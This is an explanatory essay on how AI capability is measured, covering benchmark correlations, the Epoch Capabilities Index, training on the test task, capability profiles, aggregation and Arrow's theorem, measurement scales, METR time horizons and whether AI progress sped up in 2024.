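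People also change what they work on when they have AI, which makes it harder to say how much AI helps. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives its author's best guesses for April 2026. It estimates that the work engineers at leading AI companies were then doing might have taken them 3 to 20 times as long without AI, but that some of this work was worth doing only because AI had made it quick. It guesses that the engineers would have been equally happy to work without AI if they could do everything 1.6 times faster. It puts the speedup in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, since progress also depends on computing power and other kinds of work. By November, according to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two.

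### Sudden use and gradual benefit

When a model crosses a task threshold, people can start using it much more while gaining little at first. In the example with a 10-minute check, a person should delegate none of their 60-minute jobs to a model that succeeds 16% of the time and all of them to one that succeeds 18% of the time, but the second model saves only 48 seconds per job on average. The saving is small because 18% is just above the break-even point, where delegating a job takes as long on average as doing it oneself.

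Users also have different thresholds, so total use and total benefit can rise smoothly even though each person switches all at once. Suppose many people have 60-minute jobs, and the time they need to check the model's work is spread evenly from zero to 60 minutes. Someone whose check takes 30 minutes needs a success rate above 50%, and someone whose check takes 45 needs one above 75%. The share of people who should use the model then equals its success rate, *p*. Averaged over everyone, including those who don't use it, the time saved is 30*p*² minutes per job, which is 7.5 minutes at 50% and 24.3 minutes at 90%.

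But people sometimes switch after their break-even point, because they have to learn how to use the model and rearrange their work around it, or because they may have given up on an earlier version. If everyone in the example with the ten-minute check waits until a model would save them at least 20 minutes per job, they will all start using it when its success rate reaches 50%. The benefit then jumps from zero to 20 minutes per job, even if the success rate has been rising steadily for years.

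Something like this may have happened with agentic coding, in which a programmer gives a model a whole task and lets it edit files and run tests by itself. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers' daily work had changed substantially since the start of the year, and that they were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. A modest improvement, with no sudden change in the benchmark trend, may be enough to cause a shift this large if it lets people leave an agent alone long enough to do something else.

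## Whether benchmarks measure one general capability or several

A company choosing a chatbot for thousands of employees can sensibly go by average score if benchmarks mostly measure one general capability. If they measure several unrelated capabilities, the average depends heavily on which tests it includes.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls whenever the other rises. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Suppose five models take a mathematics test and a coding test, and the models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in mathematics rank 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5 in coding. The rank correlation is then 0.70.

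Epoch AI calculated rank correlations among 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time. The figure is about 80% within a category and 75% between categories. A coding test therefore predicts a model's rank in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

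Some of these correlations are based on very few models, because Epoch AI included any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would show a correlation of 0.70 or more by chance about 12% of the time. The median across many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any single pair.

### One large component and a small one

Principal component analysis summarizes a table of benchmark scores. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, the second is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component would capture all the variance if every benchmark spread the models out in the same way, but only slightly more than a twelfth if there were 12 unrelated benchmarks and many models.

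The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component captures (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 75% for two benchmarks, 60% for five and 51% for 40. The same share therefore reflects a weaker correlation in a study of five benchmarks than in a study of 40.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first principal component captures about half the variance in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The component's weights are all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an ordinary average of the benchmark scores. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the models with the most similar results, which may have made the data look slightly more orderly than they are.

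The second component is much smaller and is borderline statistically significant when compared with random data. It has positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or works through a long task, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". Claude's high score means that it is weaker at mathematics than its general level would suggest, not that it is bad at mathematics.

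Other researchers have also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a related method, to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and raising that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must work on separately, which they do because customers want models that are good at many things.

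Separate skills can produce the same benchmark scores as a single general ability. Suppose each unit of money spent on a skill raises its test score by 20 points and has no effect on other skills. Four developers spend one, two, three and four units respectively on each of mathematics, coding and translation, so their models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on all three tests. Every correlation between tests is 1, and the first principal component captures all the variance. A single ability at four different levels would give the same results. A developer could distinguish the two explanations only by spending money on coding alone and checking whether translation also improved.

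Epoch AI proposes a test that outsiders could run. They would find a benchmark of something unusual that no developer has trained for, and check whether its scores follow the general component. The scores should follow it in a deep world but might not in a contingent one. However, outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks qualify. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

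Epoch AI treats the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data also supports this view, though that training might still improve other skills. For the company choosing a chatbot, the distinction matters most on tasks that no developer has worked on, where a high average is a good sign only if abilities carry over from other tasks.

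Psychologists have argued about a similar question for more than a century. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores on mental tests. Psychologists broadly accept that the scores correlate but disagree about whether a single mental capacity is the cause. One alternative, which dates from 1916, is that each test draws on many small abilities and different tests share some of them. If two tests each draw equally on ten independent abilities and share seven of them, their scores have a correlation of 0.7. Shared abilities alone could produce correlations between benchmark scores about as high as those Epoch AI found.

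### Models from different years and of different sizes

Comparing old models with new ones also inflates correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that among models released in the same year, mathematics and coding scores are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of five points. If both averages rise by 20 points a year, the correlation across four years of models is about 0.95. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

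Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance before he subtracted each benchmark's linear trend over time and 77% afterward. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten correlations were still positive. Time therefore accounts for some of the agreement but apparently not most of it.

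Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a share of about 60%. Two of the tests, MMLU and the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, were also close to saturation by then, so the remaining differences may have been mostly noise. The single strong factor found across 156 models is better evidence, and it counts against Krakauer's claim.

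Krakauer also sees a sign of specialization in the fact that most of the remaining correlations are negative once the general factor is removed. But the arithmetic almost guarantees this. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, the expected average correlation is −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

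Model size has a similar effect to time. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for parameter count. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which Kearns regards as a proxy for size.

That description seems too strong, since size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the factor. Removing the effect of size is also debatable. If larger models are better at everything because they have more of some general ability, size is a cause of that ability, and subtracting its effect removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

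### Practice for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed that language models trained on material that resembles a benchmark, such as text in a question-and-answer format, tend to score higher on it than equally able models that weren't. Similarly, students who work through past papers tend to do better in an exam than equally able students who don't, even if none of the old questions come up. They call this practice "training on the test task" when models do it, and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. It differs from leakage, in which a model sees the actual test questions.

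"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 53 models on MMLU and GSM8K. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones that used the same amount of computing power by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on material similar to the benchmarks, and the newer models no longer had a significant lead. As a check, they gave this kind of training to half of the older models. This produced gaps like the original ones, which disappeared when the other half received it too.

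The experiment shows that practice alone can create such a lead. It probably created the original lead too, because the older models gained far more from the extra training. Practice also let smaller models score above chance on MMLU, which supports the idea that the apparent jump in MMLU scores came partly from models failing to handle the multiple-choice format.

A developer who prepares a model for every popular benchmark can raise the correlations between benchmark scores, while developers who prepare for different benchmarks can lower them. To see what happens when every model is equally prepared, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained a separate copy of each of 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks, 1,464 copies in all, and then ran the tests.

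They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| | Models as released | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order | 76% | 88% |
| Tau between the two mathematics tests | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau between benchmarks and perplexity | 0.48 | 0.74 |
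| Variance captured by the first component | 70% | 86% |

Zhang and colleagues call the agreement between benchmarks modest and Epoch AI calls it high, but much of this apparent conflict comes from using different statistics. When models are tested without practice, two benchmarks rank 76% of model pairs in the same order, which is almost exactly what Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.73 implies.

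The results after practice look like evidence for a deep world, but they measure what Zhang and colleagues call potential, which is how well a model does after being trained for the task. A user who does no further training gets the performance in the middle column. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, so size alone would have made many of the rankings agree. Most of the tests were multiple choice, and none of the models was among the leading commercial systems, whose developers often make this kind of training difficult.

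Many newer benchmarks also have no practice questions to train on. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to get similar agreement without them, using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. If equal practice became standard, developers might have less reason to train for particular leaderboards. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyzes developers as players in a game. Under current benchmarks, some developer always has a reason to change strategy, so the game has no stable outcome. With equal tuning before the test, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

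### Capability profiles

Some researchers would replace the single number with a capability profile, which reports separate levels for several abilities. One reason is that an average can hide complete failure. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that is always right about one group of people and always wrong about another. If the second group supplies 5% of the test data, the system's accuracy is 95%. Reporting rules have begun to address this, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks testers to explain how their overall and broken-down results relate.

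A profile needs a list of abilities, and statistics alone have not produced an agreed one. Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Another study that year found one general factor. The ADeLe Team, a research group that developed 18 scales for AI evaluation, attributes such conflicts to narrow collections of tests and a changing population of models. Factor analysis can find only abilities on which the tested models differ. If all of them can read English, or none can plan a month of work, that ability will not appear as a factor.

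The ADeLe scales avoid this by fixing the abilities in advance. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe how the method works:

1. Experts write a rubric for each of 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.
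2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o did this for 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. The model under evaluation answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers plot its success rate at each level of demand, leaving out questions that demand more on any other scale.
4. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

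Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail, because the question demands 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2. Comparing averages would suggest that the model will succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

The profiles of 15 models show that abilities do not all improve together. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length gained most in mathematics and logic, in picking out relevant information, and in understanding what other people think. The last of these gains was measured on only about 300 questions.

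Zhou and colleagues then tried to predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly. They scored their predictor by how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictor scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of each question matched it on familiar tasks, scored 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. For each model it made predictions about, the fine-tuned model needed 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the first predictor needed four seconds on an ordinary processor.

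These are good results, especially on unfamiliar material, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having 18 scales. A fairer comparison would use a one-number model that also had a good estimate of each question's difficulty. The ADeLe Team says the ECI predicts less well because it has only one dimension. That explanation is plausible, but these results don't test it.

The first version of ADeLe also covers only text questions, and few of them test social understanding or work that takes many steps. It has too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models of early 2025, let alone those of late 2026. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help extend it.

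### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns points out that people care whether a model can do mathematics, because they might want it to file their taxes, and don't really care about its score on a mathematics benchmark.

The ADeLe Team used its scales to compare the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the questions actually measured. SciBench, a collection of science problems, had the most overlap, at 40%. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had 17%, and nine of the 14 had none. A benchmark can have little or no overlap because its questions also require other abilities, or because they are all about equally difficult. Three tests of reasoning about time, for example, covered too narrow a range of difficulty.

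A benchmark with an overlap of zero can still be useful, and the figures depend on the ADeLe rubrics and on how wide a range of difficulty the team requires. But if a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test each require both abilities, their scores will correlate whether or not the abilities are related. Some of the general component may therefore come from how people write benchmarks.

Kearns tried to extract better-defined abilities from the scores. His statistical analysis assumes that model size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the task scores, and it allows for measurement error. He found three substantial factors rather than one dominant one, and they account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the variance that the tasks share. Roughly, the largest covers simple counting and parsing, the next covers sarcasm and common sense, and the smallest covers keeping track of many steps.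 Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so the factors might partly reflect how hard the tasks are.

To test his model, Kearns predicted the results of the strongest fifth of AI models on a task he had left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. His model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the average improvement came from one task, about sequences of events in time.

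### A four-axis version of the ECI

A 2026 extension of the ECI also covers people. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles but close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale must rank people either above or below a given model, so it can't represent both results.

The extended version gives each model or group of people four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and gives each benchmark four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄. Its formula is

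score = *g* + (1 − *g*)σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

where *g* is the score from guessing, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ordinary index. From the benchmarks with the purest weights, the researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. On the science axis, the best models are above every group of people, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence they are around the level of a skilled generalist and still below the experts.

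The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version, by about 30 times the standard error of the difference. Part of the improvement probably comes from including people, whose strengths differ from the models' far more than the models' differ from each other.

The data barely support four axes. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six for each model or group of people. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of axes unless the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and some forecasts of when models will overtake people shifted by months or years as a result. The legacy axis provides little information about current models, since nobody has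 run them on the old tests that define it.

The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one. If a benchmark gives two abilities a weight of 1 each, a model with levels of 4 and 0 gets the same predicted score as one with 2 and 2. This prediction is wrong for a job that needs both abilities, like the foreign invoice that a model can't finish without converting the currency. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

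Profiles are also harder to use than a single score, which lets a buyer rank models directly. With 18 scores per model, one model will often lead on knowledge and another on reasoning. To rank them, the buyer must decide how much each ability matters, which amounts to choosing the weights for a new aggregate.

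## Whether the weights and units of an aggregate score mean anything

In the invented example of two models, A scored 90 and 40 on two tasks, and B scored 66 on both. With equal weights, B leads by 66 to 65. If the first task counts for 60% of the total and the second for 40%, A leads by 70 to 66. A leads whenever the first task's weight is above 52%. An employer whose work is 60% task 1 and 40% task 2 has a good reason to use the 60/40 weights. The publisher of a general leaderboard doesn't know what readers will use a model for, so it has no such reason to choose any particular weights, including equal ones.

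Giving every test the same weight does not give every subject or every test the same influence on the aggregate score. If a benchmark has ten mathematics tests and two coding tests, mathematics counts five times as much as coding. Tests on which models differ widely also affect the ranking more. If scores run from 20 to 80 on one test and from 60 to 64 on another, the second test can change the order only of models that are less than four points apart on the first.

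The weights in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) result from the calculation and are not chosen by hand. Each benchmark score implies a capability level, and the index is close to a weighted average of these levels, with steeper benchmarks counting for more. If a model scores 50% on two benchmarks and one has twice the slope of the other, the steeper one gets four times the weight.

The choice of benchmarks can change whether AI seems to be speeding up. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, probably from a larger set of internal benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares how Anthropic's Mythos model did on this version and on Epoch AI's. Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's version put it on trend. Todd could not get a clear explanation of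 the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top end of Epoch AI's.

### Benchmarks as elections

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a multi-task benchmark as an election, with models as candidates and tasks as voters. Some benchmarks average each model's scores across tasks, while others use only the order of the models on each task. For example, HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University, ranks models by how often they beat other models.

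Using only the order avoids the problem of tests with different spreads, but it runs into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. If there are at least three models and the tasks could rank them in any order, no method of combining the rankings can always meet these conditions:

1. No single task decides the whole ranking.
2. If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
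3. The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Win rates violate the third condition. As an example, Zhang and Hardt compare three models, here called X, Y and Z, on nine tasks, then add a fourth model, W.

| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

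At first, X and Y tie for the lead with ten wins each. After W is added, Y leads X by 19 wins to 16, even though the order of X and Y hasn't changed on any task and W loses to Y on all nine.

Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured how easily those rankings change. They considered replacing some of the correct answers in a task's answer key with random ones. This moves every model's score toward what guessing would get but keeps the models in the same order on that task. Suppose half the answers on task 2 of the first example become random, and each question has four options. A's score falls from 40 to 32.5 and B's from 66 to 45.5. A now leads on average, by about 61 to 56, although B is still ahead on task 2. Randomizing half the answers has the same effect on the ranking as halving the task's weight.

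Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of random answers that would change each benchmark's ranking of models most. They compared the size of that change with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically and about 1 if the rankings are random. The table shows three of their benchmarks. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language tests, and OpenLLM is a leaderboard of models that anyone can download.

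| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that changed order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% of the table |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% of the table |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% of the table |

The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96. Part of this is arithmetic, because if every task ranks one model above another, any weighted average will too, so weights matter only where tasks disagree. The reported changes are worst cases, because the search could make 99% of a task's answers random, which almost removes the task. When at least half the answers had to stay correct, only 13% of the pairs on OpenLLM changed order, though one model still moved by 45% of the table's length.

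Zhang and Hardt also tested 11 benchmarks that use win rates. They ranked the top fifth of the models, then added weaker ones chosen to disturb the order. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one of the top models moved by at least half the length of their ranking.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that Arrow's theorem requires a method to work for every possible set of rankings, whereas real rankings tend to have patterns. They studied benchmarks that score models on several measures, such as accuracy and speed, and treated each measure as a voter. When the rankings lack a helpful pattern, majority voting can produce a cycle in which each model loses to another. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length. The researchers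 found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

The circles disappear if the models can be arranged along a line so that every measure's ranking has a single peak and falls away on both sides. Majority voting then gives a consistent order, which doesn't change when another model joins. Gordienko and colleagues tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and 1,426 of them (41%) showed this pattern in all 57 subjects. Stable rankings are therefore possible more often than one might expect from Arrow's theorem, but a leaderboard's publisher has to check for the pattern.

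Developers can also exploit a close ranking. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the election comparison to study training aimed at particular tasks, and assigns each task a cost of manipulation. In the example with equal weights, A's developer needs just over two more points on either task to overtake B, and would presumably choose the task with the lower cost.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

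Even with agreed weights, an average makes sense only if the sizes of the numbers mean something. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as with runners' finishing places, where the gap between first and second might be a hundredth of a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and time do, so we can say that one thing is twice another.

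A score of 80% on a test means twice as many correct answers as 40%, but it does not necessarily mean twice the ability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares an autopilot, for which the last fraction of a percent may matter most, with a system for making scientific breakthroughs, for which any success could be transformative. The value of a ten-point gain can therefore vary greatly with the task and the starting score.

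An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another, but we need an interval scale to say that progress has sped up. Suppose the best model scores 50%, 80% and 95% on a benchmark in three successive years. The yearly gain falls from 30 points to 15, so progress seems to be slowing. In log-odds, the gain rises from 1.39 to 1.56, so progress seems to be speeding up slightly. The ECI's formula uses the log-odds scale, in that equal differences in log-odds on any one benchmark correspond to equal differences in capability.

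The choice of scale can also reverse a ranking, even when the weights are equal. If we average the log-odds of the scores in the first example and convert the averages back to percentages, A gets 71 and B still gets 66.

Some useful comparisons stay the same even if the scale is stretched or squeezed. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model has an ECI of 157.3 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in March, so on this index Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the leaders. That figure depends only on which model scored higher and on the dates.

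### What a collection of tasks can show

A forum post about AI progress charts argues that most benchmarks are grab-bags of tasks, and that people read too much into the shape of their curves. According to the post, such a benchmark can roughly rank models and show when one reaches a milestone, such as solving a certain kind of problem. But it can't show that progress is slowing, or that models are halfway to superhuman ability, because the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

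The post's main example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 very hard mathematics problems. If a new model solves 60 more of them than the last one, its score rises by 20 points. The model may be much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that it needed for 60 similar problems. People would have to look at the problems to find out, and the author points out that they would then be using the benchmark as a set of test cases rather than as a ruler.

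Sometimes even the ranking of two models is doubtful. One model might solve 60% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest, while another solves 40% and 20%. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much the hardest problems should count.

Combining many benchmarks would help if their distortions were unrelated. The post's author is unsure but doubts that they are, partly because designers tend to build tests that separate the models available at the time. If the distortions of 20 benchmarks with the same trend had even a modest correlation of 0.3 with one another, averaging all 20 would reduce the distortion only about as much as averaging three benchmarks with unrelated distortions.

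An average with a distorted scale can still put models in the right order, but the distortion makes a smooth line through 40 benchmarks weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. The author has more confidence in measures with natural units, such as the profits an AI agent makes or METR's time horizon.

### The curve behind the index

Lewis argues that the intervals of a capability index come from the assumed shape of the curve that links capability to scores. For a benchmark with a slope of 1, the ECI's logistic curve treats score increases from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% as gains of one unit each. Under the complementary log-log, another standard S-shaped curve, the same increases would be gains of 0.64, 0.48 and 0.36 units, so progress that looks steady on the ECI would appear to slow down.

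Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem by itself, because a different curve would alter small differences between models but leave the broad picture much the same. He is more concerned that the ECI assumes every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted or stretched. Without this assumption, we could stretch any part of the capability scale, redraw each benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores, so the data would determine only the order of the models.

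There is good reason to doubt that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions have a difficulty of 0 and half have a difficulty of 6, all with a slope of 1. As a model's capability rises from 1.5 to 4.5, its score rises only from 41% to 59%, because it already gets most of the easy questions right at 1.5 and still gets most of the hard ones wrong at 4.5. If every question had a difficulty of 3, the score would rise from 18% to 82%. A logistic curve can't be steep, then flat, then steep again, so the index would mismeasure progress on a benchmark with only easy and hard questions.

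Lewis's other objection is that people design benchmarks around the models they want to test. Designers want a test that is hard but not impossible for current models and that distinguishes between them. If progress slowed while new tests became sensitive to smaller differences, scores could rise as fast as before. The index's slopes are supposed to correct for this, but this works reliably only if the curves have the same shape.

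IQ tests have a similar limitation. They rank people fairly well, but their designers chose the scale so that scores follow a bell curve. It is therefore partly a matter of definition whether going from 85 to 100 is the same gain in intelligence as going from 130 to 145.

### Time horizons and the size of a step

Lewis accepts that time horizons have a real zero but denies that capability rises in proportion to them, even though hours are a fixed unit and so seem to avoid these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability on an interval scale, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

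The result depends partly on which horizon we use. With 80% horizons, the step was about 40% as large as all earlier progress, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 were very uncertain. But on both horizons, the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than the step from zero to Opus 4.1.

The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks much smaller when counted in doublings of the time horizon. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has a time horizon of 0.04 minutes. There are about 13 doublings from GPT-2 XL to Opus 4.5 and 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so the newer model adds about a tenth to the progress made between GPT-2 XL and Opus 4.5.

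Lewis prefers to count doublings of the time horizon because the time a task takes someone seems to multiply, rather than rise by a fixed amount, as the task gets harder. People's times on the same task also tend to differ by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes, as those of METR's contractors and maintainers did. If so, the time horizon of a steadily improving model will grow exponentially. In METR's results, each doubling corresponds to roughly six extra points on the whole set of tasks.

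This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that each doubling is an equal gain in capability. It depends on the intuition that one version of Claude can't be a bigger advance than the whole history of computing. People can often compare large gaps without a proper scale. Lewis's example is that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Minutes may still be the right unit for someone who cares about hours of work rather than capability in general. An employer who pays by the hour might well value a 12-hour job at more than twice a five-hour one. Similarly, Lewis thinks economic measures such as willingness to pay may be the least bad, because they at least use the right unit for economic value.

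### Did progress speed up in 2024?

These doubts apply to Epoch AI's claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI took the 17 that each had the highest ECI when they came out, and compared a straight line through their scores with a line that bends once. The bend fit best at April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5.

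Epoch AI resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. After a penalty for its extra flexibility, the bent line did better than the straight one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on the penalty. This is fairly good evidence of a bend in the index, but Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a curve that speeds up gradually.

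In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index of coding tasks called WeirdML. It judged each curve by how well it predicted the results of later models, to avoid favoring curves that only fitted past data. On the first three measures, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line about two to three times as steep. Several smooth curves did nearly as well. A single straight line fitted WeirdML best, but that index had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models.

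Epoch AI's September 2026 update found that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. The two trend lines were nearly five points apart when the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. At the slower rate, a gain of that size would have taken about nine months.

Lewis offers a different explanation, that the mix of benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Adding these benchmarks to the index may have shifted its measure of general capability toward what the new models did best.

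Changing an index's weights could make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose models gain a steady ten points a year in reasoning and four in general knowledge. An index that weights reasoning at 30% and general knowledge at 70% will rise by 5.8 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse those weights, the index will rise by 8.2 points a year, about 40% faster.

With the same change in weights, reasoning would have to improve nearly seven times as fast as knowledge to produce the 85% increase that Epoch AI found. A change in the mix could therefore easily explain part of the bend, but it could explain all of it only if the change were very large or the two abilities improved at very different rates.

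As some evidence for his explanation, Lewis notes that benchmarks from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, as he would expect if the scale had tilted toward the newer models' strengths. But questions that require several correct steps in a row should have steep slopes anyway, so the steeper slopes don't show that the tilt happened. He also points out that WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, is a single test with a fairly shallow slope. Epoch AI attributes the WeirdML result to developers not having focused their training on work with so few attempts and no tools. Both explanations predict WeirdML's straight line, so that result isn't evidence for one over the other.

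Epoch AI treated METR's data as a cross-check, because growth in the time horizon also sped up, by about 40% in October 2024. Lewis suspects the two measures share a flaw. METR's collection combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and he thinks the longer ones separate models more sharply. If so, steady progress would appear to speed up once models had finished the short tasks, which corresponds to a score of about 25%.

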